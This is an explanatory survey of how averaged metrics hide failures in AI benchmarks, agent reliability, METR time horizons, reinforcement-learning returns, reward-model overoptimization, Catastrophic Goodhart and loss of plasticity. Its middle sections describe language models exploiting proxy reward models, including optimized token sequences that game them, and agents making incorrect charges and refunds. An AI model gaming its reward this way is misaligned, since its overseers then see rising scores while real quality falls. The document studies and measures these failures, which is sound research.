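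Five models attempting a prompt four times each have 20 chances to fail, and one failure is enough for the filter to keep the prompt. The filter has an 88% chance of keeping a prompt that such models fail 10% of the time, but a 2% chance of keeping one that they fail once in 1,000 attempts. Troublesome questions therefore make up a much larger share of the benchmark than of ordinary use. If one easy question in 50 were troublesome, and a model failed 3% of those and none of the rest, it would fail 0.06% of easy questions overall.

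Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so nobody chose the prompts to catch those particular models. But new models may share weaknesses with their predecessors, and of the seven models used for filtering, three were from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. This may have favoured OpenAI's newer models, which took three of the top four places.

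The headline figure also has no human comparison. On the original prompts in the final benchmark, one person working without tools was right 90.8% of the time, which is below the top models' pass@1. Even that figure overstates human accuracy, because the team had removed the questions that people often got wrong. Nobody asked the same person the same question four times, so it is unknown how often a careful human would get all 16 answers right.

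### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Humanity's First Exam covers single answers. Rabanser and colleagues defined twelve metrics for agents, which take many steps and use tools. They sorted the metrics into four groups and modelled them on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on each run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
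| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail; when data formats change; when the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration (stated confidence matches the success rate); discrimination (higher confidence on tasks that succeed); Brier score, which reflects both |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no rule violation; severity of the violations |

The main formulas are short. If an agent succeeds on a share p̂ of its runs at a task, then:

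outcome consistency = average of (2p̂ − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task that it always solves or always fails, and 0 on a task that it solves half the time. Each robustness metric is the accuracy under a disturbance divided by the ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.9. The Brier score compares the agent's confidence c with the result y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

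Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Under the Brier score, an agent that fails a task after giving itself a 90% chance of success receives a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.09 if it had given itself a 30% chance. Rabanser and colleagues calculate their overall score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score as the only measure of predictability.

The metrics are meant to be independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency partly depends on it. An agent that fails at random 2% of the time has a true score of 0.92 on this formula, while one that fails at random 30% of the time has a score of 0.16, even though neither agent's failures follow a pattern. The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time will score 0.2 on average instead of its true score of 0.

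### Reliability over 24 months of new models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service. The team used 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

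Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also gave it five rewordings of each request, made its tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of its data. They turned off random word choice in the models that allowed it. Results still varied between runs, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's output, and one changed word can lead an agent to take different actions.

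Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Most handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Over time, their confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA they got no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a large model has more ways to attempt a task.

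Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a page on the project's dashboard, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. It also distinguishes tools that assist a person from agents that act alone. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of requests can still be useful because a programmer reviews its work. The same failure rate is unacceptable in an agent that manages a database unattended.

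More recent models may succeed more consistently, at least on simple tasks. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, family pass^4 rose from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These gains don't contradict the earlier finding, because family pass^4 rises with accuracy, and Rabanser and colleagues were trying to measure reliability separately from accuracy. That distinction doesn't matter, though, to a user who needs 16 correct answers in a row.

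The overall score leaves out safety because averaging can hide a rare catastrophe. Suppose an agent scores 0.90 on each of the other three dimensions and commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of tasks. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, so including safety would raise its average from 0.90 to 0.92. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit, which no gain elsewhere can offset. They found fewer violations in recent models, but incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common kind.

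### Would a capable enough system be reliable anyway?

Two agents with equal accuracy below 100% can differ in whether their failures are predictable, so reliability needs its own measurement. One objection is that reliability will follow from capability, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but answer that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

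The objection has some force even below 100% accuracy, as the range for pass^4 shows. At 80% accuracy, pass^4 can be anywhere from 41% to 80%, so an operator learns a great deal by measuring it. At 99.9%, it must lie between 99.6% and 99.9%, and measuring it adds almost nothing. But a busy agent may face the same kind of task 1,000 times, and the chance that a system with 99.9% accuracy succeeds every time could then be anywhere from 37% to 99.9%. The accuracy a system needs therefore depends on how often people use it, as well as on how much harm a failure does.

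The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues state themselves. Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and 26 tasks is a small basis for a trend. The team used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and a different one could give different results. A language model judged the safety violations. Turning off random word choice may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. Consistency also isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is of little use.

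### Time horizons above 50% success

The evaluation organisation METR summarises progress in AI with a time horizon, the length of task that an agent can complete with a given probability. The length is the time a skilled human needs, whatever the agent itself takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers run each agent six times per task, mainly on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, and fit a curve that relates success to task length. The curve can be written as:

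P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the task length and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The headline figure, h, is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent is as likely to fail as to succeed.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each task in that last group, its pass^4 across all these tasks would be about 35%, compared with 6% if it had a 50% chance on every task.

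Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon considerably. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025). These two numbers determine the whole curve, so we can calculate what it implies for higher success rates.

| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
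| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | About 9 minutes (calculated) |
| 99% | About 30 seconds (calculated) |

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The last row therefore follows only from the curve's assumed shape.

The newest horizons are much longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, estimates 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's measure, found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons and grew at a similar pace. If that ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of a little over 5 hours.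 Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% is equivalent to going back about eight months.

The ratio is uncertain, partly because METR doesn't measure the two horizons separately. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) said that both come from one curve with two parameters, so an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent improves on very long tasks. In March, METR (2026) added that the 80% figure is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. Errors in the human completion times also tend to lower the 80% figure and raise the 50% figure for the most capable models. The true gap may therefore be smaller than fivefold.

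The assumption that tasks get steadily harder as they get longer is also doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty barely changes for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. In that range, a small change in the required success rate can change the horizon a lot. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes and the calculated 90% horizon of 9 minutes are both in this range. An estimate of about 5 hours for the newest models is outside it, where Fithian found the usual assumption fits better.

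Horizons may be far shorter for real work than for METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the two using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own research. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for tasks inside OpenAI and 9 minutes for tasks inside Google. He compares these with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, 133 times the OpenAI figure.

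That estimate comes from converting a general index of AI capability into METR's units. It looks too high, because METR's own November figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, not 80%. Replacing the estimate with a fifth of METR's figure, or 5.4 hours, shrinks the gap from 133 times to about 27 times. Some of the remaining gap may come from requests that no one could complete as written, an objection Naam also discusses. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80% success, so its horizon at any higher success rate would be zero.

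## What does average reward hide in reinforcement learning?

Averages matter more in reinforcement learning than in most of AI because training maximises them. A developer adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to raise its expected (average) return. Two policies with the same expected return score equally on this objective, even if only one of them ever fails badly.

### Two policies with the same average return

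Policy A earns a return of 100 in every episode. Policy B earns 110 in 99% of episodes and −890 in the other 1%. B's mean return is:

0.99 × 110 + 0.01 × (−890) = 108.9 − 8.9 = 100

| Statistic, calculated over episodes | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 100 |
| Median | 100 | 110 |
| Interquartile mean | 100 | 110 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 100 | −90 |
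| CVaR, worst 1% | 100 | −890 |

The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. All of B's disasters fall in the lowest quarter, so this statistic ranks B above A. The interquartile range, a common measure of spread, is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It is zero for both policies, so it does not show that B's results vary. Only CVaR, the average over the worst fraction of cases, ranks A above B.

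A short test can miss B's disasters. There is a 37% chance that 100 episodes contain none, in which case B averages 110.

### How discounting shrinks late disasters

Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, adds a second distortion. With a discount of 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 at step 500 counts as:

0.99^500 × 1,000 ≈ 6.6

Suppose a reckless agent earns 1 unit at each of 500 steps and then loses 1,000, while a careful agent earns 0.9 at each step and loses nothing. The reckless agent ends with a total of −500 and the careful agent with 450. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, however, the loss counts as only about 6.6 units, less than the reckless agent earns in its first seven steps. The reckless agent then scores higher, at about 93 to the careful agent's 89.

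| | Reckless agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward, no discount | −500 | 450 |
| Return with a discount of 0.99 | 92.8 | 89.4 |
| Return with a discount of 0.999 | −213 | 354 |

Training with a discount of 0.99 therefore favours the reckless agent. That discount is reasonable if each step has a 1% chance of ending the episode for an unrelated reason, since few episodes would then reach step 500. It is a poor choice if the agent is certain to reach that step.

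Published scores may still count the late disaster in full. Researchers often report the undiscounted return, as Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). A policy that had ranked higher in training would then score −500 on the test.

### From random seeds to trimmed means

When researchers began to reform how they report returns, they first worried about whether a result would hold up if someone repeated the training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the two learning curves differed so much that a statistical test treated them as coming from different distributions.

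Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and in some of those splits the two groups will look very different by luck. A researcher who trains only five times has one group and can't tell whether it was lucky. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer. The code also mattered, as three implementations of the same algorithm, with the same size of network, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running task.

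Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, also examined how bad the worst results were. They measured variation over time within a training run, between training runs, and between episodes played by a finished policy. For each, they proposed a measure of spread based on the interquartile range and a measure of risk based on CVaR. The risk measures for a training run cover the worst drops from one checkpoint to the next and the worst falls from an earlier peak. In their tests on simulated robots and 60 Atari games, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

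Policy B shows why both kinds of measure are needed, since its interquartile range is zero even though its worst 5% of episodes average −90. The paper's formula for CVaR returns 100 for those episodes instead of −90, because it uses a shortcut that fails when many episodes have the same reward.

To compare algorithms across tasks, Chan and colleagues rank them on each task and average the ranks. This avoids mixing games with different scoring scales, but it again discards severity, because the second-ranked algorithm could be slightly riskier than the best or disastrous. They advise looking at each task separately as well. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) still uses their approach, applying CVaR to repeated episodes of agents trained to defend computer networks.

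Agarwal and colleagues returned to the problem of too few runs. A mean score over many games can depend on one or two of them. On the game James Bond, two algorithms scored above 50 on a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. A median avoids this problem, but it doesn't change if an algorithm scores zero on nearly half the games. It is also noisy. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, drew smaller sets of runs from the results, and found that a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs, which is more than most research groups can do.

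They recommended the interquartile mean because it is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean and needs far fewer runs than the median. It trims training runs, not episodes, and each run's score is already an average over 100 episodes. If every run produced policy B, the interquartile mean would be about 102, slightly above A's 100, with no sign of the −890. Averaging within each run dilutes the disasters, and trimming then removes most of the runs with two or more disasters.

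This trade-off makes sense for comparing algorithms. A researcher wants to know which algorithm will usually train the better agent and can do only a few runs, so it helps to use a statistic that leaves out rare extremes and gives a stable answer sooner. But an operator deploys one finished policy and has to deal with every failure, including those the statistic left out.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend two statistics that keep more of the low scores. A performance profile plots the share of runs that exceed each possible score. The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. Calculated over single episodes with a target of 100, it would be 0 for A and 9.9 for B.

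Studies often still use the interquartile mean as their main metric. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests how well agents cope with modified versions of games they have learned, does so because outliers can inflate an ordinary mean. But the interquartile mean excludes the lowest quarter of scores as well as the highest, and the lowest scores may be the most informative in a study of robustness.

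### When the proxy reward rises and quality falls

Even a statistic that keeps every result can mislead if the reward it summarises is flawed. Developers of language models often can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. That score is a proxy reward, and the language model can learn to exploit its errors.

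*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because repeatedly asking people would have cost too much. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

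They plotted the scores against the distance between the trained model and the original one. The usual measure of this distance is KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives output x, and P(x) is the probability under the trained model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

- Picking the best of n answers: d(α − βd)
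- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model. For the best of n answers, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gold score loses all its gains at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using tests with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

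Larger proxy reward models and more comparison data led to higher gold scores. Most developers add a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the trained model moves away from the original. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found this decline in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted them about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of comparison data but didn't find an explicit law for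 its effect.

A developer who watches only the average proxy reward won't see when quality peaks. *Evaluation Blindness* adds that the KL divergence can stay within its limit, so both standard curves can look healthy while quality falls. To detect the decline, the developer has to have people or a better model score some answers during training.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Simple noise in the reward model can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve. Gao and colleagues show that choosing answers with a high proxy score then gives:

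gain in quality = gain in proxy score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and error have equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy score is a gain in quality. Quality rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it can fall only if the error follows some other distribution or depends on the answer's quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what can happen when the error is heavy-tailed, which they define as having a tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They proved that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model in KL divergence. The proof constructs such a policy:

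1. Choose a very high reward threshold t.
2. Raise the probability of outputs that score above t until they make up a share c/t of all outputs, and scale down the rest evenly.
3. The mean reward rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of the outputs now earns more than t.
4. The cost in KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log((c/t) / F(t)), where F(t) is the original model's chance of scoring above t.

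If the tail is heavy, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. The table below shows this for c = 10, with the mean reward rising by at least 10 in every row.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs moved above it | KL divergence if F(t) = 1/t² | KL divergence if F(t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
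| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail in the third column, the gain in the last row requires almost no KL divergence from the original model. The trained model behaves like the original in 99,999 of 100,000 outputs and earns its extra reward from the remaining one. If that reward is an error, the model's answers are no better on average than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic", but they don't mean that any single output causes great harm, and their theorem doesn't specify what the rare output contains. With the exponential tail in the fourth column, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 at every threshold, so a KL penalty can prevent it.

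The result doesn't apply if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality. In that case, if quality itself has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the best policy's quality as high as one likes. The result also doesn't apply if the reward has a maximum, but capping rewards can hide real disasters. They give the example of a stock-trading agent that would lose any incentive to consider huge gains or losses. The two policies above show the same danger, because limiting every return to between −200 and 200 raises policy B's mean from 100 to 106.9, above A's.

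The theorem also proves only that such a policy exists. Training has to find the extreme outputs before it can make them more likely, and it will probably never sample an output with a one-in-a-trillion chance. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow during training, which could leave room for real improvement.

Tests for heavy tails in two open reward models mostly found bell-shaped distributions. An automatic search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. If a model produced the search's best text 1% of the time, its mean reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it may have missed better-hidden errors.

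If those reward models are typical, heavy tails don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on quality instead, and they describe a case where this alone ruins the result. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but its error on middling answers, those between −1 and 1, has a standard deviation of 2. About one answer in a billion has a true quality of 6 or more, while roughly one middling answer in 1,000 gets a score that high. Nearly all the highest scores therefore go to middling answers, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero.

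### Tests with artificially heavy tails

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the idea by making the tail of the reward distribution heavier. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and checked the results with a stronger one. In some runs they raised each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This keeps the answers in the same order but greatly increases the weight of extreme ones. At the 8th power, an answer that scored 3 counts 6,561 times as much as one that scored 1.

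With the altered rewards, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under a penalty based on Rényi divergence. Rényi divergence is a family of distance measures that react more strongly when any output becomes much more likely than before. For the last two rows of the table above, with the heavy tail, second-order Rényi divergence is about 4.6 in both cases, while KL divergence is 0.08 and 0.00015.

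Zhang and colleagues also ran a test without building in a heavy tail. They let a model search for token sequences that exploit a reward model, even if the text was nonsense. The rewards developed a heavy upper tail under the KL penalty, and the score from an independent reward model rose and then fell. Under the Rényi penalty, the tail was thinner and the independent score levelled off.

These results support the general warning that a KL penalty is weak protection against extreme rewards. They don't reproduce the proof's construction, where reward grows while the KL divergence vanishes, because here quality collapsed as the divergence grew. The comparison between penalties is also not quite even, because Zhang and colleagues gave both the same weight, and Rényi divergence of the orders they used is never smaller than KL divergence. Part of the Rényi penalty's advantage may therefore come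 from holding the model closer to the original. Their mathematical guarantee covers only tails thinner than a power law such as 1/t².

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that models trained against an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding, since stopping early also avoids the decline. But when the reward model was retrained to give cautious scores to unfamiliar answers, models trained against it did better without the penalty. This suggests that correcting the reward model's overestimates can work better than limiting how much the language model changes.

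### What training logs reveal

Reward can mislead developers for a long time. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a run in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

The training code can also be at fault. *Evaluation Blindness* describes a bug in TRL, a widely used library for training language models. One part of the calculation should use a separate ratio for each token, comparing the token's probability under the current model with its probability under a reference model. With a certain setting, the library instead used the average ratio for the whole answer, so three tokens with ratios of 0.5, 1 and 3 would each be treated as 1.5. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with a published specification.

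The paper argues that loss and reward curves would have looked normal throughout an affected run. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't show such a run or measure how much harm the bug did. It also says that no available training signal could reveal the bug, yet lists an audit of the token ratios as a way to find it, which needs only numbers that the training run already calculates.

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes detailed logs of a training run that went wrong. A small model was being trained to write tools, each a Python function with a description of how other models should call it. An automatic check rejected any tool whose description didn't match its code. Tools that passed were scored on a set of test questions, and a language model judged their quality. Rejected tools scored zero on the questions.

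| Training step | Reward | Average test score | Tools that failed the check | Wrong function name | Wrong parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.39 | 34.9% | 23.4% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 1.81 | 0.47 | 10.4% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.03 | 0.56 | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 2.04 | 0.68 | 9.4% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 2.12 | 0.66 | 2.6% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 1.64 | 0.50 | 23.9% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| 7 | 1.40 | 0.33 | 28.6% | 14.1% | 14.1% |

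Reward rose for five steps and fell sharply at the sixth. The separately logged violations showed that many tool descriptions now named a function that didn't exist in the code or listed the wrong parameters. The drop could easily have been blamed on the model that used the tools to answer the test questions, because the team had just updated it. But with tools that passed the check, that model still answered 5.26 of 8 questions on average, compared with 5.44 a step earlier, so the rejected tools account for nearly all of the drop in the test score at step 6. They don't account for all of it at step 7, when the average for tools that passed the check had fallen to about 3.7 of 8.

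Tam and colleagues blame an inconsistency in the reward. The automatic check gave zero to a tool with a missing function, while the judge only halved its score. But they also report that the system stopped broken tools before the judge saw them, in which case the halved score would never have applied. Another of their explanations fits better. The judge gave high marks to code divided into several helper functions, the model adopted that style, and the function name in the description no longer matched any of them. The final version of the system trained for 60 steps, but it differed in several ways, so its success doesn't establish the cause.

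They describe the coming failure as invisible in the total reward and recommend logging each type of violation separately. The separate figures helped to locate the fault but gave no earlier warning, since the share of wrong function names was zero at step 5. Their proposed alert, which triggers when more than 10% of tools fail the check, would have gone off at step 6, when the reward was already falling. It would also have gone off at steps 1 and 2, while the model was still learning the format.

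The clearest case of the total hiding a problem came earlier, at step 4, when the share of tools that failed the check rose from 2.1% to 9.4%. The reward still went up because the tools that passed did so much better on the test questions.

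## How can a network deteriorate inside while its score holds steady?

A training log can split a total reward into its parts, but each part still measures what the network does now. Developers often train a network further on a new task or fresh data, and its current score doesn't show how well it will learn.

### Same outputs, different ability to learn

A test score depends only on a network's outputs, while further training depends on the weights that produce them. At each training step, an algorithm calculates the gradient, which measures how the error changes as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Two networks with different weights can therefore give the same answer to every test question but respond very differently to further training.

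In a network with normalization layers, steady growth in the weights can slow learning without changing any of the network's answers. These layers rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size, so if every weight feeding into one doubles, the layer's output stays the same. But the gradient for those weights halves, as *SingularClip* (2026) explains. Since the weights are also twice as large, a step of plain gradient descent changes them by only a quarter as much relative to their size.

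*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if it can no longer learn new information as effectively as a network of the same design that starts from random weights. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at tasks it has already learned. A network can lose plasticity while still performing as well as before on all its old tasks.

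Besides weight growth, researchers look for dormant units and a low effective rank. A dormant unit is an artificial neuron that responds to almost no inputs. In the common ReLU design, a unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If a unit outputs zero for every training example, its gradient is also zero, so training stops changing its incoming weights. Some papers call such a unit dead. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) uses "dormant" for units whose output is always positive, so counts of dormant units may not be comparable across papers.

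Effective rank measures how many independent features a layer uses. The table below shows the activations of two versions of a three-unit layer on three test cases.

| Test case | Version A, units 1 to 3 | Version B, units 1 to 3 | Final output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 6 |

Version A multiplies its units by 2, 4 and 6 and adds the results. Version B multiplies unit 1 by 2, and its other two units are dead. If training moved a network from A to B, its rank would fall from 3 to 1, but its test outputs would not change.

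Suppose the next task requires outputs of 2, 4 and 0. Version A needs to change only one output weight, from 6 to 0. Version B's outputs stay in the ratio 1:2:3 whatever its output weights are, so the closest it can get is about 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1. Training the incoming weights as well could change how unit 1 responds, but units 2 and 3 receive no gradient, so their incoming weights wouldn't change.

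Real layers are rarely this clear-cut, so researchers use a continuous measure. They calculate the singular values of the table of activations, which show how strongly the layer responds along each independent direction, and convert them to shares p that add up to 1:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ · ln pₖ)

Version A has three equal singular values and an effective rank of 3, while Version B has one nonzero singular value and an effective rank of 1. A layer with singular values of 8, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of about 1.9. Another common measure, the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the variation, gives 3 for the same layer. A rank from one study therefore can't serve as a threshold in another that uses a different formula.

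### Two thousand tasks in a row

The standard demonstration of lost plasticity comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They paired up the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make a long sequence of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They trained a network on each task in turn, using 1,200 images, and then tested it on 200 others. The tasks don't get harder over time, so a drop in accuracy on later tasks means the network is learning less well.

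Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, most did little better than a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixel values, and some did worse. The learning rate and network design affected when the decline began, but Dohare and colleagues found a severe drop across a wide range of settings.

In a second experiment, the network first learned to distinguish five categories of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. Accuracy would fall anyway as the number of categories grew, so the researchers compared the network with one retrained from scratch at each stage. The continuously trained network was better at first, but fell behind after 40 categories and ended up 5% less accurate. Without this comparison, a developer would probably have blamed the whole decline on the harder task.

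The third experiment used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. The task did not change during training. Average reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode. By then, most of the network's units were dormant and its rank had fallen sharply.

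Dohare and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss with continual backpropagation, which replaces the units that contribute least. In one case, it replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. Each new unit gets random incoming weights, but its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. Networks trained this way kept their plasticity for as long as the image experiments lasted, which shows that the loss is avoidable. But the result doesn't identify the cause, because the method both reduces the number of dormant units and raises rank.

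### Does internal collapse come first?

If a network's internals reliably failed before its performance did, developers would have an early warning. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) studied the order in which these failures occur in PPO. They trained agents on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five runs of each setup, and tracked the rank of the last hidden layer.

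The inputs to that layer's units grew larger on every task. Rank eventually declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot setups (four robots, each with two types of unit). Performance collapsed in three games and on three of the four robots. In at least two games, therefore, rank fell without a collapse in performance, although longer training might have produced one.

Rank declined slowly before the failures, then dropped sharply as performance collapsed. A developer tracking rank would have seen a long deterioration with no clear sign of when the agent would fail. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. In most tasks, the critic's rank dropped sharply only after the agent had begun to play badly and rewards had become scarce, so its low rank can't have started the decline in performance in those tasks.

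After a collapse, every unit in the policy's last hidden layer was dead, so the agent chose its actions in the same nearly random way whatever was on the screen. Developers often monitor a policy's entropy, or randomness, because a low value is a sign that the policy has become too narrow. That check would have missed the collapse, because the entropy in these runs was high.

PPO has a safeguard that should have prevented such a sudden change. Once an update has changed an action's probability in a given state by more than a set limit, such as 20%, training on that state stops pushing it further. But the safeguard treats each state separately, which works only if the network can tell states apart. Suppose only one unit is still active, and its value is twice as high in state Y as in state X. An update that raises an action's probability from 50% to 55% in X will raise it to about 60% in Y.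 Training on X can therefore keep raising the probability in Y after Y has reached its limit. Moalla and colleagues found the worst breaches of the limit around the collapse in rank, which suggests that each problem made the other worse.

The researchers measured plasticity directly by training saved copies of the network, for a fixed amount of time, to match the outputs of a randomly initialised network. Later copies were left with more error, and the error rose sharply around the collapse, which helps explain why the agents never recovered.

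To test whether the internal changes caused the collapse, Moalla and colleagues added a penalty for large changes in the last layer's features from one update to the next. Rank rose, fewer units died, and agents no longer collapsed in two games where they had collapsed before. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the internals and performance improved. But the penalty also restrains the policy in other ways, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rank. The researchers claim a causal link mainly for the period around the collapse. Their networks were also small and had no normalization layers, so larger modern systems may behave differently.

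### When plasticity falls, and why

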